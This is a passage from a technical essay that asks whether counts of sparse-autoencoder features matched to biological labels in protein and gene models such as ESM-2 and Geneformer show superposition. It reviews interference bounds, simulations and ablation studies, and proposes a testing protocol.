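Even if a researcher found more than $d$ distinct concepts in one layer, each with a direction that matched it perfectly, this would not show that features outnumber neurons, because the labels readable from an activation vector may be combinations of a few things that the network represents.

A network might represent two attributes of a protein, whether it sits in a membrane and whether it is an enzyme. If each attribute has its own axis and is either $+1$ or $-1$, every protein lies at one of the four corners of a square. A yes/no label marks each corner as positive or negative, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible labels. A single dictionary feature with a threshold can match a label if a straight line separates the positive corners from the negative ones.

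A line can separate the proteins that have a label from those that don't for 14 of the 16 labels. The two exceptions group opposite corners, as in "an enzyme or a membrane protein, but not both". Two of the 14 are trivial because one applies to every protein and the other to none. This leaves 12 useful labels, such as "membrane protein", "enzyme", "membrane enzyme" and "enzyme outside a membrane". Each has a direction and a threshold that give an F1 of 1, even though only two attributes vary.

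The number of labelings a plane can produce grows quickly as attributes are added. With three attributes, a plane can produce 104 of the 256 possible labelings of a cube's corners. With five, the number is 94,572, which is more than the number of features in the Geneformer atlas.

The definition used by Shi and colleagues rules out such cases because it requires a feature's value to be the weight on one of the directions whose weighted sum is the activation vector. In the square, the two attributes already account for the whole vector, so "membrane enzyme" has no direction of its own. Shi and colleagues also distinguish reading a feature's value from identifying its direction. A high F1 is evidence that a label is readable, but counting the underlying features requires finding the directions that the network uses.

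#### Combined concepts

Composition could easily produce large counts in a protein model. Suppose that a network has 100 directions for protein families and 20 for kinds of site, all at right angles. For a residue at site $j$ in a protein of family $i$, the activation vector is

$$x = u_i + v_j$$

The dot product with $u_i + v_j$ is 2 for the right combination, 1 if only the family or the site is right, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5, this direction picks out a single combination, such as the active site of one enzyme family, without errors. There are 2,000 such combinations, so 2,000 concepts can be read perfectly from 120 dimensions.

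An SAE would tend to learn the combinations as separate features, because a family feature and a site feature together add 2 to the penalty on activations, while one combined feature adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The dictionary could then contain hundreds of narrow features, each firing on a few residues in one family. Lu and colleagues found that most of the labelled features in RumiFold are narrow in this way. Their finding doesn't show that RumiFold builds these features by addition, but a count of narrow detectors can't rule this out.

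#### Related labels

Labels can also depend on one another. For example, "helix", "helix of at least 10 residues" and "helix of at least 20 residues" are three nested concepts, but a single number, the helix length, is enough to determine which of them apply.

The 143 concepts in InterPLM include several closely related labels. Five domains appear twice, as numbered copies. Zinc fingers have a general label and three labels for specific types, and the large and small ATPase domains of the protein RuvB have separate labels. A unit that fires on one residue in each of the two RuvB domains, and nowhere else, has a precision of 0.5 and a domain-level recall of 1 for each label. That gives an F1 of 0.67, so it would match both concepts.

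#### Patterns that need more than one direction

Some properties don't correspond to a single direction at all. An alpha helix turns by about 100 degrees with each residue, so residues seven places apart face almost the same way. In the protein model ESM-C, the activation vectors along a long helix follow a similar rhythm, in which residues seven places apart have similar vectors. A simple way to produce this would be to store the angle in a plane:

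$$x_i = \cos(100^\circ \, i) \, u + \sin(100^\circ \, i) \, v$$

where $i$ is the position in the helix, and $u$ and $v$ are two directions at right angles.

The dot product with any direction in this plane rises and falls along the helix, so no single direction stays active throughout. A wide SAE could divide the circle into seven parts and learn one feature for each, each firing on about a seventh of the residues. If these features fired only in helices and at least once in every helix, domain-level recall would count all seven as perfect matches for "helix". The result would look like seven features in two dimensions, although the network is storing one angle.

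Curved patterns like this can also make dictionary features hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues built ProtSAE partly because ordinary dictionary features often mix several nonlinear concepts. Such a feature may not match any label, even if the network represents every concept the feature mixes.

### More active features than dimensions

Superposition works only if features are sparse, but the features in some protein SAEs aren't. In the SAEs that Setlur and colleagues trained on ESM-2 8M, whose activation vectors have 320 coordinates, the average residue activates 335 features in layer 2, 252 in layer 4 and 727 in layer 6.

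These counts are small fractions of the dictionary's 10,240 features, but in layers 2 and 6 they exceed the vector's 320 dimensions. Even someone who knew which 335 features were active could not work out their strengths from the vector alone, because with 335 unknowns and only 320 equations, many different sets of strengths would produce the same vector. The SAE's activation values therefore can't all be independent quantities that the network stores and a later layer could recover.

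In layer 4 the average is below 320, but interference would still be severe. If $k$ features with strength 1 point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, their combined effect on the readout of another feature has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 252 active features in 320 dimensions, this is 0.89, nearly as large as the signal of 1 from an active feature.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out how many dimensions are enough for a reliable linear readout. For $n$ features in random directions, with $k$ of them active and no other noise, the interference on every readout stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

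$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a network needs few extra dimensions to add inactive features. Active features require many more. With 10,240 features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives about 103 dimensions per active feature, so the 320 dimensions of ESM-2 8M would be enough for three.

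This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Learned directions can do better than random ones, and Vompa notes that nonlinear decoders can recover features that a linear readout can't. But no decoder can recover all the strengths when they outnumber the coordinates, unless the strengths follow a pattern that it can use.

This does not refute superposition in ESM-2, because the number of active features also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Setlur and colleagues chose the settings that best preserved the network's predictions, which favours SAEs with many active features. Many of the activations are probably weak corrections that reduce the reconstruction error. Other SAEs are much sparser. Parsan and colleagues allowed 100 active features in the 2,560 dimensions of ESM-2 3B, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 by the same estimate. Kendiukhov allowed 32 in the 1,152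 dimensions of Geneformer, which gives about 0.17. By this measure, the small network behind the best-known result is poorly suited to finding a sparse code.

### Is 143 a lower bound?

The best reply in defense of superposition is that we shouldn't expect 143 to be the full count, because Swiss-Prot records only part of what the network represents. The true number of features could be well above 320.

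The list is incomplete, since Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the dictionary features and some of the unlabelled ones respond to recognisable structures. The network also has to represent things that the 433 concepts leave out, including the amino acid at each position and the transmembrane regions. If each of the 143 concepts used one dimension, everything else would have to fit into the remaining 177.

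A rough extrapolation shows how strong this reply could be. If 143 concepts account for 20% of the dictionary features, and the rest of the dictionary has as many concepts per feature, the total is

$$\frac{143}{0.2} = 715$$

which is more than twice the number of dimensions. Even if only a third of the unlabelled features were as informative as the labelled ones, the total would be about 334.

The extrapolation is weak mainly because it compares 143 concepts from six layers with the 320 dimensions of one layer. If a single layer matched 60 concepts, the same extrapolation would give 300, which is fewer than 320. The calculation also assumes that unlabelled features represent new concepts, but many may be split, combined or spurious. 143 isn't strictly a lower bound on the number of underlying features either, because some of the labels are copies or combinations of others.

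Larger networks don't settle the question either. Simon and Zou found additional concepts in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which makes it more likely that the small network's count of 143 understates what protein models can learn. But the larger network also has 1,280 dimensions, so the count would have to be much higher to exceed them. Superposition in protein models is plausible and may well be common, but the case for it depends on an estimate of what the labels miss, which the number of matches doesn't provide.

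### What a valid count requires

A count of underlying features would be evidence for step 4 if it met the following conditions.

1. **It covers one layer.** The features and dimensions have to come from the same activation vectors. Adding up concepts from several layers is valid only if the dimensions are added up too.

2. **The list is longer than $d$ after merging related labels.** For ESM-2 3B, this means more than 2,560 concepts that remain separate once numbered copies, synonyms and different cut-offs on the same quantity have been combined.

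3. **Each concept adds something of its own.** Researchers need examples in which one concept changes while the others stay the same, and the activation vector has to change in a way that the other concepts don't predict. "Membrane enzyme" fails this test if the vector is just the sum of "membrane protein" and "enzyme".

4. **One decoder recovers all the features together.** Shi and colleagues measure recovery of feature $i$ by

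$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[z_i]}$$

   where $z_i$ is the true value and $\hat{z}_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researcher has to state the required accuracy and test it on ordinary inputs, where several features may be active at once.

   The kind of decoder matters as well. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension, where the single number is $z_1 - z_2$ and each feature is independently on with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. It fails only when both are on, so

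$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

   for each feature, or about 0.99 if each is on 1% of the time. The best linear decoder never gets above 0.5. A researcher who required accurate linear recovery would count no features in superposition here, while one who allowed a ReLU would count two.

5. **The count doesn't depend on the dictionary.** It should stay about the same when the researcher changes the SAE's width, sparsity, type or random starting point. The numbers of matching pairs found by Parsan and colleagues don't meet this condition. Their count of concepts in the 3B model is the same for both kinds of SAE, but it is less than a tenth of that model's dimensions.

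## Tests that bear directly on superposition

None of the biological studies described so far has counted more than $d$ distinct concepts in one layer. Researchers can also look for the side effects of storing more features than there are neurons. Readouts should interfere with one another in a predictable pattern, and the interference should get worse in a narrower network. Researchers can use simulated data to check whether the available tools would detect this, and interventions to check whether the network uses the directions those tools find.

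### Overlap and interference

Suppose that researchers have merged duplicate and nested concepts and estimated one direction for each concept that remains. Put these directions, each of length 1, in the columns of a matrix $W$. The *Gram matrix* $G = W^\top W$ lists their overlaps: $G_{ij}$ is the dot product of directions $i$ and $j$, and every diagonal entry is 1. If the concepts have strengths $z$, the activation vector is $Wz$, and its dot product with direction $i$ is

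$$z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} G_{ij} z_j$$

The sum is the interference. For the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the Gram matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where all three features are present, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The readouts are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so after a ReLU only the first feature remains, at less than half its true strength. $G$ and the strengths determine these errors exactly.

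But overlap doesn't always cause errors. For example, two features in a plane could have directions 60 degrees apart, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Their overlap is $\tfrac12$, but the vectors $b_1 = (1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ and $b_2 = (0, \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3})$ read both features perfectly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes a feature's *representation vector* $a_i$, which the network adds to the activation vector, from its *probe vector* $b_i$, which reads the feature back. Interference depends on $b_i \cdot a_j$, so researchers need the matrix $B^\top A$ of these products as well as the Gram matrix.

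Perfect linear readout of $n$ features requires $B^\top A$ to be the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $B^\top A$ has rank at most $d$, since the vectors have only $d$ coordinates. Suitable probes can therefore remove all the interference among up to $d$ linearly independent directions, but not among more than $d$ directions.

The resulting loss of accuracy has a definite size if the concepts are uncorrelated across residues. The best linear readouts then satisfy

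$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le d$$

because each one is a weighted sum of the same $d$ coordinates. For 433 uncorrelated concepts in 320 dimensions, the average $R^2$ is at most 0.74. Correlated labels can break this limit without superposition (ten copies of one label could all score 1 using a single dimension), which is another reason to merge them first. A nonlinear decoder isn't subject to the limit, so the evidence to look for is a single nonlinear decoder that accurately recovers more than $d$ concepts.

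F1 can stay high despite the loss. A yes/no feature present on 1% of residues has a variance of about 0.01, so an error of 0.1 on every residue reduces $R^2$ to about zero. A threshold of 0.5 would still perfectly separate residues with the feature from those without it, so F1 would be 1.

Superposition also predicts that, even with the best probes, false positives for concept $i$ should cluster on residues where some concept $j$ with a large positive $b_i \cdot a_j$ is present. Without superposition, they should not cluster this way. A probe for TonB-dependent barrels may respond to other beta barrels simply because they look alike, so the test has to use pairs of biologically unrelated concepts.

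The pattern could be faint. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the Welch–Rankin bound, which states that among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For 433 directions in 320 dimensions this is only 0.029, and errors in estimating the directions could easily be larger.

The studies covered here measured how much feature directions overlap but didn't compare the overlaps with readout errors. Kendiukhov found that pairs of Geneformer features that tend to fire together are hardly closer in direction than other pairs (a difference of 0.075 standard deviations). To support superposition, a test would have to show that the small overlaps between directions predict readout errors.

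### How many features fit in a layer

Garg and colleagues also work out how many features a layer can hold if a later layer has to read them linearly. They assume that at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and they require every readout to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. If any two directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together disturb a readout by less than $\varepsilon$. Random directions can achieve this, and the proof implies that suitable directions exist whenever

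$$d \ge \frac{4k^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln m$$

An error of up to 0.5 still separates present features from absent ones. With that tolerance, the formula guarantees that the 2,560 dimensions of ESM-2 3B can hold about 22,000 features if at most four are active at once. With five active, the guaranteed number falls to about 600, fewer than the 2,560 features that could each have an orthogonal direction.

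Cleverer arrangements can't help very much. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$$

so the cost of active features is nearly quadratic for any choice of directions and probes. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of a vector needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. The near-quadratic cost also applies to yes/no features read with a threshold, which is the form that most biological labels take.

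These guarantees cover every combination of $k$ features, including the worst. In most combinations the interference partly cancels, so Vompa's condition for a typical input grows with $k$ rather than $k^2$. For 10,240 features in 2,560 dimensions, with the same allowed error and a 5% failure rate, Vompa's condition allows 24 active features, compared with four under the worst-case formula.

The theory shows that superposition is possible but doesn't show that a protein model uses it. It does suggest another test. If features are in superposition, readouts should get worse on residues where many features are active, while adding rarely active features to the network should do little harm. Without superposition, well-fitted probes should be about as accurate on residues with many active features as on others. Labels are a poor way to count active features because they miss so many. The number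 of active dictionary features may be a better measure, although it depends on the SAE's training.

### Varying the width of the network

If a network uses superposition, a narrower version should fit the same concepts into fewer dimensions, with more interference, and eventually lose the rare or less useful ones. Without superposition, a network can keep at most one concept per dimension, so widening it beyond the number of concepts should not change how cleanly they can be read.

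Comparing ESM-2 models of different sizes can't test this because the larger ones also have more layers and parameters and make better predictions. The 3B model matched more concepts than the 8M model, but this may only be because it learned to recognise more domains. Learning more concepts also increases crowding, which counteracts the relief from extra dimensions. Setlur and colleagues ran their annotation pipeline on the 35-million-parameter ESM-2 and got results similar to those for the 8M model. They wanted to know whether the pipeline works on another network, so they didn't measure interference.

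A controlled experiment would train several networks on the same data, with the same number of layers, and vary only the width of the residual stream. Researchers would compare the networks at equal prediction loss, using one fixed list of concepts that all of them can detect. The test would be clearest with very narrow networks. With 433 uncorrelated concepts in 64 dimensions, linear readouts could average an $R^2$ of at most 0.15, and the largest overlap would be at least 0.12, about four times the minimum for 320 dimensions.

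Matching the loss is the hard part. A network with 64 dimensions may never predict residues as well as one with 320, so researchers would have to stop training the wider network early. A partly trained network may arrange its features differently from a fully trained one, so the comparison would be worth repeating at several levels of loss.

### Simulated data with known features

When researchers build the activation vectors themselves, they know how many features the vectors contain and can check what an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, the same ratio Simon and Zou used for their dictionary. About 20 features were active in each vector. They gave each SAE the correct width and the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

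When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

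This was a difficult case, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere heavily, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't include the ReLU SAE that Simon and Zou trained. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct vectors fairly well from the wrong directions. It also suggests that a protein SAE will miss rare domains first, and those make up much of the Swiss-Prot list.

Cui and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. They prove that when the true directions form a regular shape, such as three evenly spaced directions in a plane, an SAE can minimise its reconstruction error by using exactly those directions and still compute the wrong strengths. In the example above, it would compute 0.3, 0 and 0 when the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Full recovery is guaranteed only as features become so sparse that almost no input has two at once.

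Correlated features cause another kind of error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from features that can overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. When correlations were stronger, SAEs explained more variance but detected true features slightly less accurately, consistent with earlier findings that SAEs merge features that often occur together. One type of SAE also explained more variance as superposition increased, apparently because it was fitting the interference.

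Scoring methods can also hide duplicates. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two recovery scores for the benchmark's version with 16,384 true features. One pairs each dictionary feature with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities. The other pairs each dictionary feature with its best match, even if several share the same one. InterPLM counts matches in the second way. Pairing each Swiss-Prot concept with only one dictionary feature would be an easy improvement.

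#### Simulated gene expression

The closest biological equivalent is Schuster's (2024) *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* Schuster simulated gene counts from a chain of hidden variables that stand for core cell programs, cell types and batch differences. Schuster then compressed the counts with an ordinary autoencoder and tested whether SAEs could recover the variables from the compressed vectors.

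The SAEs recovered the gene counts and the hidden variables directly behind them almost perfectly. The original core programs, further back in the chain, didn't appear as individual SAE features. Schuster found that the SAEs didn't identify the variables significantly better than PCA, ICA or SVD. If methods limited to $d$ directions do as well, a good match between SAE features and known variables isn't evidence that the variables outnumber the dimensions.

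The simulation also shows why a match count is unreliable. For TopK SAEs, the number of dictionary features per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary width, although the true number of variables stayed the same. The best SAEs with an L1 penalty used one to five features per variable.

Schuster's variables are the causes of the data, but a network may represent something else, and an SAE can't recover a variable that the network has discarded. Schuster checked whether the network had kept each variable by using linear regression to predict it from the compressed vectors. Variables far from the observed counts were harder to predict, and larger autoencoders sometimes preserved them less well even when they reconstructed the data better.

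A simulation without superposition would be especially useful for interpreting InterPLM. Researchers could place 300 sparse features in 320 dimensions, at right angles to one another but rotated away from the neuron axes, then train a dictionary of 10,240 features and apply the usual scoring. If few neurons but thousands of dictionary features matched, it would show that the pattern Simon and Zou found can arise without superposition.

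### Stability across training runs

If dictionary features correspond to something in the network, SAEs that start from different random values should find the same ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) acknowledge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs trained on language models often don't, but they argue that a core of stable features still exists. In their theory, a network has a fixed set of *atomic features*, and wider SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common.

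The tests used two text-embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of around 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, whereas PCA directions mostly had no matches, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned as it grew further, so feature splitting may be partly temporary.

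A researcher could count only the features that recur across seeds, widths and training sets, and compare that number with $d$. This would exclude many accidental features, but not every duplicate or combination. Every SAE may learn the same combined feature if its parts always occur together, and Peng and colleagues' theory requires each feature to sometimes occur without the others.

We would also expect stable features from a network with fewer features than dimensions, so stability supports superposition only if the number of features exceeds $d$. The 70% figure amounts to roughly 2,900 features, which may not exceed $d$, since text embeddings often have thousands of dimensions.

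There is little evidence from biology. Schuster trained SAEs with several seeds on a gene-expression model and found similar numbers of live features and similar proportions of broad and cell-type-specific ones. Two SAEs could match on these measures without sharing any directions. Comparing the directions in all 20 SAEs that Simon and Zou trained for each layer would show how many features recur and would take little compute.

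### Steering, ablation and gene knockdowns

A match with a biological annotation shows that a direction tracks a concept, but the network might not use that direction. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activation along the direction and measuring how the output changes.

Simon and Zou tried this with collagen-like sequences, where glycine occurs at every third position. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a masked residue three places later. Then, only at the visible glycine, they raised the activation of one of three features that normally fire on such repeats. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the masked position too. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats and gradually faded. Three features that simply detect glycine changed the prediction only at the position where they were altered.

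The contrast is good evidence that ESM-2 uses these directions to continue a periodic pattern. It doesn't show how many features are involved, because all three periodic features had the same kind of effect and could be pieces of one underlying feature.

Setlur and colleagues removed features from layer 4 of ESM-2 8M and measured the effect on its *contact map*, a prediction of which residues touch in the folded protein. Feature f/373 is associated with how far apart in the chain these residues are. As they removed more of it, in 11 steps across 20 proteins, the measure of this separation in the contact map changed steadily. Contacts between residues tens of positions apart changed the most. According to the paper's text, these contacts became less likely, but a figure caption describes an increase.

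They then removed 200 features, one at a time, across 947 proteins. For a significant share of the features, the linked geometric property changed more than it did when they removed a control feature of similar sparsity. They call the experiment preliminary.

Kendiukhov ran a similar test on 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer. He set each one to zero in 200 cells and compared the change in output for genes that fit the feature's annotation with the change for all other genes:

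$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta\text{output for annotated genes}|}{|\Delta\text{output for other genes}|}$$

The median was 2.36, and six features scored above 10. The same test on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, meaning no specificity. Kendiukhov suggests this is because he had to replace the real expression levels with a constant.

Some of the specificity in Geneformer follows from the method. The annotations come from the 20 genes on which a feature is most active, and setting a feature to zero directly changes only the vectors of genes on which it was active. Those vectors would change more than others even if the feature's direction had no biological meaning. Removing neurons or random directions that are active on the same genes would show how much specificity the method produces on its own.

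Kendiukhov also tested the features on data from cells in which researchers had used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to turn down one of 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors. For 92 of the genes, at least one feature changed significantly. But the features that responded matched the genes the transcription factor is known to regulate in only 3 of the 48 cases. With an SAE trained on cells from more tissues, this rose to 5 of 48.

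Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The database of known targets is incomplete, and only 2.5 features responded per gene on average, so the test could have missed some real cases. The result limits what we can infer about a feature from a label such as "regulation of cell differentiation", whether or not the features are in superposition.

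Interventions can't establish the number of features either. For small changes, the effect of moving along any direction is a weighted sum of the effects of moving along the $d$ neuron axes. A researcher could make small changes to a 320-dimensional layer in 10,000 directions and get 10,000 different effects, but each would be a combination of the same 320 single-neuron effects.

### A feasible protocol

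A small protein model would be enough for a much stronger test, since even ESM-2 8M learns some of the labelled concepts. The steps below are ordered so that if an early one fails, the later ones can be skipped.

1. **Fix the concepts and the networks.** Merge related labels, add simple properties such as the identity of each amino acid, and keep related proteins on one side of the data split. Train networks with the same number of layers and residual widths from 64 to 640. If the merged list is shorter than a network's width, a count of labelled concepts can't show superposition in that network.

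2. **Simulate both possibilities.** Generate artificial activation vectors with the real concepts' frequencies and co-occurrence. In one version store at most $d$ concepts in independent directions, and in the other store more than $d$. Run the decoding, error and SAE steps below on both. If the results look the same, the protocol can't provide evidence either way and needs changing.

3. **Decode all the concepts together.** In each layer, fit linear probes and one small nonlinear decoder, and test them on held-out protein families. Accurate nonlinear recovery of more than $d$ concepts would count for superposition. A total that stays below $d$, with linear probes doing just as well, would count against it for the concepts on the list. Repeat the step on a network with shuffled weights, in case the decoder is working out the concepts for itself.

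4. **Compare errors with overlaps.** Superposition predicts that errors follow $b_i \cdot a_j$ for biologically unrelated concepts and increase on crowded residues. If the best probes leave no such pattern, either the concepts don't share dimensions or the interference is too small to measure, and the simulations should show which is more likely.

5. **Compare widths at equal loss.** Interference that shrinks as networks widen, together with narrow networks that keep more concepts than they have dimensions, would be strong evidence for superposition. If every network keeps at most $d$ concepts and drops the rest, that would be strong evidence against it.

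6. **Look beyond the labels.** Train SAEs with several seeds and widths, and keep the features that recur and that the known concepts and other features don't predict. If these raise the total for one layer above $d$, the case for superposition no longer depends on the length of the label list. If the total levels off below $d$ as dictionaries widen, the case against it becomes stronger, though an SAE may still miss rare features.

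7. **Intervene on the directions that remain.** Move along each direction and compare the effect with that of random directions of equal length. Superposition predicts the expected change in the output plus small side effects on unrelated concepts, in proportion to their overlap. A direction that does no more than a random one should come out of the count, and if that brings the total below $d$, the evidence no longer supports superposition among features that the network uses.
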